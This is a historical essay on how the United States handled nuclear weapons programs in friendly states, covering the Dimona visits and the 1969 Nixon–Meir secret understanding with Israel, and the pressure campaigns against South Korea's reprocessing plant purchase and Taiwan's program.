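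The AEC doubted that even frequent visits to Dimona would establish whether its nuclear material was being put to military use. It did not want to send its regular safeguards inspectors, because other governments might then suspect them of spying elsewhere. The specialists who went instead could look around but could not trace all the nuclear material through the plant's records. Algie Wells, an AEC official, acknowledged in 1963 that such visits could not rule out military use.

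Washington sought better terms for the January 1965 visit: two days, full access, operating records, independent measurements and a chance to verify where any plutonium was. Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans were "invited guests," and gave them one day. The Jewish Virtual Library records that officials told the team the visit had a political purpose, to let Washington assure the Arab states that Israel's work was peaceful. The American government therefore had its own reason to want a clean report. The three scientists found the visit rushed but thought they had seen enough. They reported that the center had no approved budget or research program for the coming year and showed no sign of an early weapons effort.

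Israel completed the reprocessing plant at Dimona in 1965. Staff spent weeks before each American visit disguising parts of the site, and Eshkol privately feared that the Americans would find the plant and expose him as a liar. Dimona's director told the 1965 visitors that the spent fuel would probably go back to France. Cohen and Burr report that Israel never returned any and reprocessed the reactor core every six months, the interval that had worried Kennedy's advisers.

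The 1966 team saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, and the AEC recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant. According to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024), several Israeli sources told the American embassy in February 1967 that Israel had finished, or nearly finished, a reprocessing plant at Dimona and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. State Department analysts found parts of this plausible and wanted the next team to check it. In April that team reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war with its neighbors approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

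The final team, in July 1969, said Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the team's AEC members also blamed their own government, which they thought was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" and did not let them ask directly relevant questions. The White House ended the visits after reaching an understanding with Israel that autumn.

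The scientists were also looking for the wrong thing. According to most American estimates, Israel had not yet decided to build a reprocessing plant and would need about two years to do so, so analysts expected warning. But a committee of atomic intelligence specialists had reported on 2 December 1960 that Dimona would include one, and John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, told Eisenhower the same that month. Yet in July 1963 McCone, by then director of the CIA, told Kennedy that an inspection might show whether Israel was building such a plant. Cohen and Burr cannot explain why the finding disappeared from later estimates, though they suggest that very few people may have known of it.

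### How outside help shortens the warning

In a statistical study, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that countries receiving "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. His term covers help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. France gave such assistance to Israel, and China later gave it to Pakistan.

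Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on ordinary civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civil help were more likely both to start a weapons program and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

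The two disagree about which nuclear exports are dangerous. Kroenig's argument implies that a supplier can sell power reactors with fairly little risk as long as it withholds enrichment and reprocessing. Fuhrmann argues that civil projects also add risk, because they leave behind trained people and equipment that make a later weapons program cheaper and more tempting. But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil agreements, so the agreements may partly result from that ambition. Both studies also have few cases to work with, because only ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons.

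Israel fits Kroenig's argument better than Fuhrmann's. The American reactor at Soreq provided experience and a cover story, but the French reactor and reprocessing plant made the bomb possible. India's 1974 test fits Fuhrmann's argument, because the plutonium came from the CIRUS research reactor.

Sensitive help also gives an enforcing power less time to respond. The American team of January 1964 estimated that Israel, "without outside assistance," would need two or three years to produce its first device once it decided to build one. But Israel had bought the missing plant from France years before. It had its first devices less than ten years after the 1957 agreement, and for more than six of those years Washington knew about the reactor but misjudged how much work remained.

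At Dimona, purchases and personnel revealed more than the buildings did. The heavy-water sale, the French workers and the unusually large training program all pointed to a bigger project than Israel had declared. The 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate that Israel secretly bought from Argentina did too, because France had promised to take back spent fuel only from uranium it had supplied. An enforcing power that notices these signs early can press the suppliers as well as the friend. After the suppliers have delivered, it has to persuade the friend to give up something the friend already owns.

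## Deciding whether to force a halt

When an enforcing power learns that a friendly state is seeking the bomb, it has to decide how much of the relationship to risk to stop the program. The United States faced this decision with Israel in 1969, South Korea in 1975 and Taiwan in 1976. It let Israel keep its weapons, made South Korea cancel its purchase of a plutonium plant, and spent more than a decade pushing Taiwan out of weapons-related research. All three governments relied on American support, and in each case most of the US officials involved wanted to apply pressure.

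### Israel and the Phantom jets

In late 1968 the Johnson administration agreed to sell Israel F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated the terms with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, and tried to make the sale conditional on Israel's signing the NPT. Israel would only repeat its pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Warnke wanted "introduce" to cover possession, but President Johnson told him to stop pressing Israel.

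Warnke stayed on for the first weeks of the Nixon administration. In a now declassified memo of 15 February 1969, he told the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel either had nuclear weapons or was very close (Burr and Cohen 2014). He called its program "the single most dangerous phenomenon in an area dangerous enough without nuclear weapons." He wanted to put heavy pressure on Israel, starting with a formal protest from the president.

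Laird agreed and asked more than once for a meeting with Secretary of State William Rogers, National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger and the CIA director. He apparently never got one. Meanwhile, his staff worked out terms. Earle (1969), in *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East*, proposed that Israel "cease and desist" from certain nuclear and missile work, give private assurances and eventually sign the NPT. In return, Washington would promise steady military aid.

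On 11 April Kissinger brought the question under White House control with National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), which ordered a review of intelligence and options. He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, perhaps because he expected its director to side with Laird. The departments replied on 30 May. Both State and Defense wanted Israel to sign the NPT and halt its program. State preferred to start with persuasion and to put arms supplies at risk only if Israel did not respond. The Pentagon wanted to make more demands sooner.

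Washington had unusual leverage because it had sold Israel the Phantom jets but not yet delivered them. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, and Elliot Richardson, his counterpart at State, agreed on a plan for two meetings with Rabin. They would not mention the Phantoms at the first, but if Rabin stonewalled, they would tell him at the second that Israel's silence put its arms requests in doubt. On 14 July Packard warned Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left American security in Israeli hands.

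Kissinger's draft memo to Nixon from about 19 July still treated the Phantom jets as a way to get Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to possess nuclear weapons. But Kissinger also thought that the United States might be unable to stop Israel, and that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." When Packard and Richardson met Rabin at the end of July, Richardson read a fairly tough statement and asked for an assurance that Israel would not possess the bomb. The administration pressed no further. Rogers did not want to state the threat explicitly, and Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. In September Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir and accepted a hidden arsenal.

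Nobody knows exactly why Nixon refused. Burr and Cohen found almost no record of how or when he overruled his officials. They suggest that Kissinger's reasoning about secrecy may have influenced him and that the split between State and Defense may have given him more freedom. The papers show that he had a means of pressure and a plan from his advisers for applying it, and that he decided not to use it.

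### South Korea's French plant

President Park Chung-hee's interest in the bomb grew out of doubts about American protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr 2017) cites research by Se Young Jang that identifies this decision as a major catalyst for Park's secret weapons program. The collapse of South Vietnam in the spring of 1975 added to Park's doubts.

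American officials pieced together evidence of the program in the autumn of 1974. Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977, and his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. One report to Kissinger, by then secretary of state, warned that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980. An intelligence study in January 1975 estimated that it could have one within ten years. South Korea could not make plutonium without the plant, so Washington concentrated on stopping the sale.

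South Korea had a respectable legal case for reprocessing. It ratified the NPT in April 1975, partly because Canada had made this a condition of selling it a reactor, and the treaty allows reprocessing under inspection. American diplomats therefore started with their own nuclear cooperation agreement with Seoul, which they read as giving Washington a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors. Two members of Kissinger's staff privately called this "our tortured interpretation" in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, but Seoul accepted it.

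Kissinger hesitated through the summer of 1975. Some of his officials thought he worried about pressing "an already uncertain ally" too hard. Lodal and Elliott gave him a choice between pressing Seoul and relying on its treaty obligations and inspections. They predicted that if work on the plant began, North Korea would ask its allies for the same capability, China and the Soviet Union might feel threatened, and Japan might move toward a bomb of its own. But they also noted that cancellation would not remove Park's reasons for wanting a weapon. Someone would also have to pay the French supplier, Saint-Gobain, which had built the plant at Dimona and wanted $4 million for its expenses.

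Congress narrowed Kissinger's options. South Korea needed a loan from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, to buy its second American power reactor, Kori-2. According to a State Department cable, two members of Congress had agreed to postpone hearings on the loan but remained "keenly concerned," and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had publicly attacked the French sale. Kissinger approved an approach to Seoul once it was clear that Congress would refuse the money unless South Korea canceled the French plant, and that France and Canada would not object.

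Ambassador Richard Sneider made the request, and South Korean officials refused. They said the plant was for study and asked why Washington did not object to Japan buying a much larger one. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ," the fortified border with North Korea. In October, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told South Korea's ambassador that a year of continuous operation would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador called the point "devastating" and admitted that cancellation "might be necessary." His government refused again on 23 October.

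Kissinger's advisers then had to decide whether to escalate. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo of 18 November, Habib and Lord (1975) considered accepting the plant under extra controls, asking for a moratorium, or pressing harder with help from Canada and France. They favored more pressure because they thought Seoul was partly bluffing and that it expected Washington to give in. They proposed warning South Korea that if it went ahead, it would lose $249 million in credits for Kori-2 and put future nuclear cooperation at risk. Their plan ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the security relationship, so it was milder than the threat to fuel supplies that Verdier describes.

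The options paper attached to the memo noted that Israel's restrictions had weakened the American visits to Dimona, and that Washington had dropped the visits to avoid vouching for the reactor. American inspectors in South Korea might end up in the same position. Sneider suggested a moratorium of two or three years, during which Washington would hint that it understood South Korea's eventual interest in a bomb. Habib and Lord rejected this because it would appear to condone the weapons program. The State Department's science bureau was less certain about the whole campaign and questioned how far Washington could legitimately press an NPT member over a small plant that might have a peaceful purpose.

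On 2 December, Kissinger chose stronger pressure. South Korea asked for "concrete information" about the nuclear aid it would get for canceling the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), and Washington replied that it would send specialists after the cancellation. Canada refused to sell its reactors without an assurance that South Korea would not build the plant, and it set a deadline. In a cable published by the National Security Archive, a South Korean official worried that his government could not cancel in time to sign the Canadian agreement on 26 January, because an American delegation would arrive only on the 22nd. South Korea gave up the plant that month.

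France made it easier to stop the South Korean sale. A French official had told the Americans that reprocessing sales brought in little money and that Paris would accept cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Kissinger told his embassy that Washington was not trying to shut French companies out of the South Korean reactor market. He later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the three governments had delivered a "knockout blow," according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

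*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes some scholars' view that Park was prepared to stop in return for compensation and held out to bargain for it. The December request for details of American aid fits this view, as does the ambassador's admission in October. Even if Park was bargaining, the threat to the loan and the Canadian reactors reduced the compensation he could demand.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

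Taiwan already had a reactor that could make plutonium, supplied by Canada and of the same model as India's CIRUS. In 1972 American analysts estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They thought Taiwan wanted the ability to build a bomb but doubted it would test or stockpile weapons, because doing so might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington.

*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) covers the next several years. In 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. They warned Taiwan that it was putting nuclear cooperation at risk, and its foreign minister told them that it had "definitely dropped" the idea. By 1976 they had evidence that Taiwan was trying again. Ambassador Leonard Unger protested formally in September, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan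 would stop all work related to reprocessing.

Within months, the Americans found that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology. American experts visited in early 1977 and concluded that much of the institute's work was better suited to explosives than to electric power. An inspector, probably from the IAEA, also found an unsafeguarded opening in the reactor's fuel pond. The Carter administration then asked for more than a promise. It told Taiwan to suspend the reactor, give up enrichment and heavy-water production, transfer its plutonium to the United States, and avoid any research that Washington judged useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in to these demands that April.

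In the summer of 1978 another American team saw signs of secret enrichment work at a military institute. Chiang, now president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate," but he gave a broader pledge against nuclear weapons. Burr wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that three years of approaches at the highest level had met with "incomplete success."

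That judgment proved correct. The CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, and in January 1988 it brought Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director, to the United States with his family. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material, which violated Taiwan's earlier commitments. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor. Chiang Ching-kuo had just died, and according to ABC17 News the Reagan administration took the opportunity to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui. In March the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) carried a report that Taiwan had closed the reactor and stopped building a secret plutonium plant.

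### Four explanations for the different answers

| | Israel, 1969 | South Korea, 1975–76 | Taiwan, 1976–78 and 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American troops and guarantees | No defense treaty or garrison | Defense treaty; about 43,000 troops after the 1970 cut | Defense treaty until 1980, then none |
| American arms | Phantoms sold but not delivered | Military aid, which was shrinking | Main arms supplier |
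| Reactor fuel and finance | Dimona ran without American fuel | Fuel for American reactors; $249 million in credits | Fuel and export licenses for power reactors |
| How far the program had gone | First devices assembled in 1967 | Contract for a plant, no plutonium | Working reactor and small plutonium facilities |
| Likely reaction of neighbors | Egypt might turn to Moscow for help | North Korea and Japan might seek weapons | China might attack or turn away from Washington |
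| Politics in Washington | Most senior officials for pressure, president against | Congress ready to block the loan | Senators supportive; 1978 law allowed a cutoff of exports |
| Outcome | Hidden arsenal accepted | Purchase canceled | Partial halts, then a shutdown |

The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy explains such outcomes by leverage. In a 2015 article on West Germany, he argues that a protector can stop an ally's program by threatening to abandon the ally, if the ally depends on that protection and can expect to keep it by complying. South Korea and Taiwan both depended heavily on the United States, and both gave in. In South Korea's case, the outcome fits his argument better than the method does, because Habib and Lord wanted to threaten a reactor loan and leave the alliance alone. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says that Washington did threaten to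 break the alliance, but links this mainly to the period after 1975, so the harsher threat may have come after the fight over the French plant. Taiwan yielded again in 1988, eight years after its defense treaty with the United States had ended. It still needed American arms and goodwill, which suggests that dependence in general mattered more than a formal guarantee.

Nixon never made the threat, so the Israeli case does not test Gerzhoy's argument. Leverage helps predict whether pressure will succeed, but a president with leverage may still choose not to use it.

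Leverage also depends on what other suppliers do. Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue in *The End of Inhibition* (2023) that the United States can change a country's calculations only if that country cannot get the same benefits from another power. Habib and Lord worried about this in 1975, when French companies were discussing reactor sales with Seoul, but cooperation from Paris and Ottawa largely removed the concern. A similar campaign would be harder now. Anderson and colleagues report that the United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied nineteen.

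Nicholas Miller argues that American policy hardened after China's test in 1964 and again after India's in 1974. Nixon's decision on Israel came between the two, during what Miller calls a "nonproliferation lull." Miller also finds that sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends on the United States. Sanctions stopped only three of 22 programs already under way, but Miller argues that this understates their effect, since governments that fear sanctions tend not to start programs. South Korea and Taiwan started theirs before Congress passed the sanctions laws of the later 1970s and did not expect sanctions.

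In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann asks why the effect of China's test would have worn off within five years. He suggests that an administration may change policy only after a test that happens while it is in office, and Miller agrees that this seems to fit Nixon. But this suggestion makes the explanation hard to distinguish from one based on each president's beliefs.

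Taiwan poses a more specific problem for Miller, since American officials were already warning it about reprocessing in 1973, during the lull and before India's test. Burr attributes their concern to Nixon's opening to China, which a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered. American interest in the program goes back to at least June 1966, the date of a report from the embassy in Taipei that the National Security Archive has published. Washington therefore didn't need India's test to start pressing a friend, though the test clearly strengthened the campaign against South Korea because it embarrassed Canada and alarmed Congress.

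In *Defending Frenemies* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that presidents accommodate an ally's program when they face an unfavorable balance of power and a pressing threat in its region, and coerce the ally when they are less constrained. In 1969 the Soviet Union was arming Egypt while much of the American army was in Vietnam, which made a strong Israel useful. The opening to China later reduced Taiwan's strategic value and gave Washington more to lose by letting it have a bomb, so Taliaferro can explain the warnings of 1973 better than Miller can. South Korea fits his argument less well. The fall of Saigon in April 1975 weakened the American position in Asia and made South Korea more anxious, yet Washington increased its pressure over the following months. Even for Israel, the record of Nixon's reasoning is too thin to confirm that the regional balance decided the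 matter.

A simpler explanation is timing. Washington had to persuade South Korea only to cancel an order that the seller was willing to lose, whereas Israel would have had to give up finished weapons and a working plutonium plant. Taiwan's case falls between the two, and suggests that a protector can make a friendly state shut down facilities it already owns, but only with years of inspections and a well-placed informant.

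The three cases show that having leverage is different from being willing to use it, and that American pressure on friendly states began before 1974. They do not establish why Israel was treated most leniently, because four explanations all predict that result: Israel had the most advanced program, it had the least need for American troops and reactor fuel, its confrontation with Washington came before India's 1974 nuclear test, and it was in a region where Washington was competing directly with Moscow.

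Cases from other countries help distinguish between these explanations. The United States pressed West Germany to stay non-nuclear in the 1960s, well before India's test. This supports leverage and early timing over Miller's second turning point as an explanation. In 1979, although Pakistan had not yet built a bomb and American sanctions laws were already in force, Washington set its objections aside once Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, as Taliaferro's argument would predict.

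## Settling it in secret with Israel in 1969

Nixon's refusal to threaten the Phantom sale left Washington with no way to make Israel stop. By early 1970 the two governments had settled on a bargain in which Israel would keep its weapons hidden and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up. Nobody has found a written agreement, so historians have reconstructed the bargain from an earlier dispute over one word, Israel's answers to three questions, several of Kissinger's memos, and both countries' behavior since.

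### The dispute over "introduce"

In March 1965 Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but neither government had defined "introduce." When Israel asked for 50 Phantoms in the autumn of 1968, Paul Warnke saw a chance to settle the meaning. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, a guide to the records of his talks with Yitzhak Rabin, describes five sessions that November. Warnke's draft agreement would apparently have let Americans check the pledge by visiting Dimona and other Israeli research sites.

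Rabin rejected this at the third session, on 8 November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said he had come to buy aircraft and not "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel." He also objected to the word "inspect," because Israel had been careful to call the American trips to Dimona "visits," which made the Americans guests. Warnke offered to change the word. Rabin replied that the two countries already had an agreement on visits, and Warnke pointed out that it did not cover the places where Israel was making missiles. Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, which had the Pentagon drop the draft.

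At the next session, on 12 November, Warnke tried to get Rabin at least to define "introducing" nuclear weapons. Rabin argued that an untested device was not yet a weapon, so a country introduced nuclear weapons only by testing them and making them public. Warnke, who thought having the weapon was enough to count as introducing it, answered that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. The exchange convinced him that Israel must already have untested devices. The CIA had told President Johnson the same thing that summer, but apparently had not told Warnke or Secretary of State Dean Rusk.

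The two men exchanged letters so that neither government had to endorse the other's wording. Rabin repeated the 1965 pledge and added that Israel would not use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke's reply, included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israelis Request Phantoms, U.S. Wants Conditions* (1968), stated that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them, and that a breach of the pledge would allow Washington to cancel any undelivered jets. Rabin worried that Israel might seem to have accepted this definition. Warnke assured him that it had not, and changed his last sentence to make that clear.

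Israel had assembled its first devices in 1967, so under Warnke's definition it had already broken its promise. Under Rabin's, it had kept the promise and could keep doing so with an arsenal of any size, as long as it stayed quiet.

### Three questions and a private meeting

The Nixon administration reopened the matter on 29 July 1969, when Richardson and Packard met Rabin. Richardson (1969), in *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a memo to the president, lists the three things they requested:

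- a report on whether Israel would sign the NPT;
- an assurance that "not introducing" nuclear weapons meant not possessing them;
- an assurance that Israel would not produce or deploy the Jericho, a missile of French design that could carry a nuclear warhead.

Rabin answered none of them. A month later he said the subject was difficult for his government so soon before an election, and left it for Prime Minister Golda Meir to discuss with Nixon in September.

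The officials who favored pressure were also prepared to accept a secret accommodation with Israel, provided it stopped short of a completed weapon. At a White House review in June, Packard had suggested that if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, Washington "could live with a secret research and development program." Under a more detailed State Department proposal, in the same declassified file as Richardson's memo, Israel would sign the treaty and Washington would tacitly agree that Israel was honoring it as long as it did not finish making a bomb.

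That limit was probably out of date. Shortly before Meir arrived, the State Department told Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb," but still advised him to ask her to promise not to possess one. On 8 September CIA director Richard Helms sent Nixon an envelope that only the president was to open. The envelope in the archives is now empty.

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September while Kissinger met separately with Rabin and Secretary of State William Rogers. Nixon later told his ambassador to Israel, Walworth Barbour, that he had dictated a record of the conversation. Barbour and Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, asked to see it. Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on a memo about their request. Burr and Cohen (2014) report in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* that neither country's national archives appear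 to hold any record of what the two leaders agreed. Meir refused for the rest of her life to discuss what Nixon had told her.

The best evidence about the meeting is secondhand. In memos that autumn, Kissinger reminded Nixon of telling Meir that his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and undertake no nuclear test program. This was essentially how Rabin had defined "introduction" the year before. Kissinger also noted that Meir had put off a decision on the NPT until after the election and had said Israel would not deploy missiles for at least three years.

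Anything beyond this is inference. In the article accompanying the National Security Archive's 2006 document release, Avner Cohen and William Burr offer "informed speculation." They think Nixon probably asked Meir to be candid, and she probably admitted, directly or indirectly, that Israel had the capability. She may also have told him that Israel saw the weapons as a last resort. Their guess about her candor is plausible because she had held since the early 1960s that Israel should tell Washington the truth. Nixon said in a 1992 television interview that he knew for certain Israel had the bomb, but he would not say how he knew.

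### Israel's answers and Kissinger's reasons

Rabin gave Kissinger informal answers early in October and delivered them formally to Richardson on the 15th. He said Israel could say nothing more about the NPT until it had a new government. It would have no missiles in operation for at least three years, because of a French arms embargo and "other factors." On the main question, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would "not become a nuclear power." His formal answer to Richardson was that introduction meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country." Rabin pointed out that this followed the language of the NPT.

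Richardson told Rabin that the reply was "responsive and succinct," but two days later he told Nixon that the answer on introduction was "not directly responsive to our request." He also thought the answer on missiles in effect confirmed that Israel meant to deploy them eventually. Kissinger was puzzled as well. When he asked Rabin how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording.

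Kissinger nevertheless advised Nixon to accept the formula. He argued that it resembled the non-nuclear states' pledge in Article II of the NPT, so Israel would be privately accepting the treaty's central obligation. This reading is generous, because the treaty's 1967 cutoff made Israel a non-nuclear-weapon state whatever it built. Israel had therefore adopted the label without making the Article II pledge.

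The formula did have a bureaucratic use. On 6 November Kissinger told Nixon that it would let the administration say for the record that it had Israel's assurance of remaining a non-nuclear state, and give it "a rationale for standing down," meaning an end to the pressure on Israel and to the argument inside the government. He wrote that Washington had pushed the issue as far as it constructively could.

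He gave his strategic reasons in a July memo. He feared that an Israeli announcement or test might lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee, according to The Washington Times (2009). He wrote that what Washington wanted "at a minimum" might be just to keep Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming "an established international fact." That month he also warned Nixon that Israel was probably more likely than almost any other country to use its nuclear weapons, because few other peoples faced a real threat to their survival (History News Network, *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*). Secrecy addressed the risk of a Soviet response but not the risk that Israel would use its weapons.

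Neither Kissinger nor Nixon had much faith in the treaty. In February 1969 the White House had directed officials not to plan any pressure on other countries to sign it. According to Morton Halperin, then on Kissinger's staff, Kissinger told him that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. Nixon therefore gave up less by accepting Rabin's formula than Warnke or Laird would have.

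The treaty question ended in early 1970. That January, several senior officials who did not know what Nixon and Meir had agreed still wanted to push Israel to sign. When Richardson called Rabin in to ask about it, Rabin went alone to see Kissinger on 23 February. He wanted the president to know that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT." He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not tie arms sales to the treaty. Kissinger recorded that he was noncommittal and promised to pass the message on.

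### The terms and the evidence for them

The surviving papers support some parts of the bargain much better than others.

| Commitment | What the papers contain | What historians infer |
|---|---|---|
| Israel will not test | Kissinger's notes that Nixon asked for this | Meir agreed |
| Israel will not declare or display its weapons | Kissinger's notes that Nixon asked for no "visible" introduction | Meir agreed |
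| Israel will not deploy missiles for three years | Rabin's formal answer of 15 October 1969 | Little; the promise is explicit |
| Washington will stop pressing Israel on the NPT | Rabin's message of February 1970, with no clear reply from Kissinger | Nixon promised this, or let Meir believe it |
| Washington will end the Dimona visits | Failed attempts by officials to arrange another one in 1970 | The White House stopped the visits because of the bargain |
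| Washington will not confirm that Israel has the bomb | The State Department's caution toward Congress in 1975 | Silence was part of the bargain, or grew out of it |

The written evidence for Israel's two most important promises is an account of Nixon's requests by a man who was not in the room. The case that Meir agreed rests mostly on what Israel did afterward. That is reasonable evidence, but Israel had its own reasons to stay quiet and might have done so without any promise.

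### Has Israel kept its side?

Israel has never announced a nuclear test. Even when Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in 1973 and Israel was in serious danger, it avoided any public display of its nuclear capability, according to the National Security Archive's article.

Israel may have tested a nuclear weapon in secret. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the ocean far south of Africa, a pattern produced by nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. A panel of scientists appointed by the Carter White House concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. An official finding against Israel would have been awkward for Carter, which is one reason to be careful with that conclusion. Many government scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed with the panel, and Carter wrote in his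 diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had set off a bomb. The question is still unsettled. If Israel did conduct a test, it broke the central term of the bargain, but in a way that let both governments go on as if it had not.

No Israeli government has declared the weapons either, although individuals have come close. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* of London photographs and a detailed account of the plant. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. His disclosures removed most outside doubt about the arsenal, but the government confirmed nothing. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, answering a question about Iran, included Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries. In November 2023 a cabinet minister, Amichai Eliyahu, called a nuclear strike on Gaza one option, and Prime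 Minister Benjamin Netanyahu barred him from cabinet meetings. Neither remark ended the government's policy of official silence.

Israel committed itself to little in its other answers. Its promise about missiles was set to expire in 1972. Rabin had said only that the next government would consider the NPT, and Israel has still not signed it.

### Has Washington kept its side?

The last American team visited Dimona in July 1969. Nobody told mid-level State Department officials why the visits had ended, and in June 1970 Robert Munn, an official on the Israel desk, was still trying to schedule the next visit. Melvin Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal from the review group because he feared its members would outvote him.

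The silence extended to Congress. In 1975 a congressman asked what the State Department knew about Israel's program, and the National Security Archive has published the internal debate that followed. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. State Department officials wanted a much vaguer answer, because a leaked confirmation "would have the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among American allies. Even in a classified hearing, the department refused to endorse the CIA's estimate. Nixon had reached the understanding without telling his own senior officials, and six years later it limited what a different administration would tell legislators.

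Later presidents put some of the American side of the understanding in writing. Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018 that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each signed a secret letter. The letters did not mention nuclear weapons outright, but Israeli officials read them as a promise that Washington would not press Israel to disarm while it faced threats to its existence. Nixon and Meir were both dead by the time Clinton signed the first letter, and Israel had reason to want a written assurance.

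The United States has also shielded Israel at the NPT's review conferences. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a practical reason for the continued silence is that acknowledging the arsenal would provoke Arab and Iranian demands to dismantle it, which would fail. But Carnegie also says the pretense makes many developing countries less willing to hold Iran to the rules. Cohen and Burr made a similar complaint in 2006 and called for Israel to tell the truth about its weapons. They noted that the Bush administration's proposed deal with India, whatever its faults, was at least being negotiated openly.

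### South Africa, Pakistan and the argument over motives

Washington later sought similar restraint from South Africa and Pakistan. Earlier research had shown how hard the United States worked to stop Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which made Israel, South Africa and Pakistan look like exceptions. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) draws on declassified documents and interviews to argue that the three were less exceptional than they seem, because Washington settled for limits only after failing to stop them. Its deals aimed to prevent tests, declarations, further steps toward usable weapons, and transfers of nuclear materials to other countries.

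South Africa offers the best evidence that such limits can matter. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site that South Africa had prepared in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, both governments protested, and South Africa abandoned its preparations but went on building bombs in secret. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, counts six weapons, which the government scrapped in 1990–91. In the forum edited by Maddux and Macdonald, the historian Hal Brands partly credits American pressure with keeping the arsenal hidden until South Africa was ready to give it up. A government that has never announced a weapon can dismantle it without a public retreat. But South Africa had its own reasons to disarm, and a single case cannot show how much the secrecy helped.

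Israel's program also overlapped with South Africa's. In *Israel and the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2004) examines a 1975 South African military document that recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles. The document supports earlier interview-based accounts that Israel had offered to sell South Africa the missiles, and it makes the claim that Israel also offered warheads more credible. No known document from 1969 shows Nixon asking Israel not to share its weapons. If Israel did make such an offer, the 1969 bargain lacked one of the most important limits an enforcing power could want.

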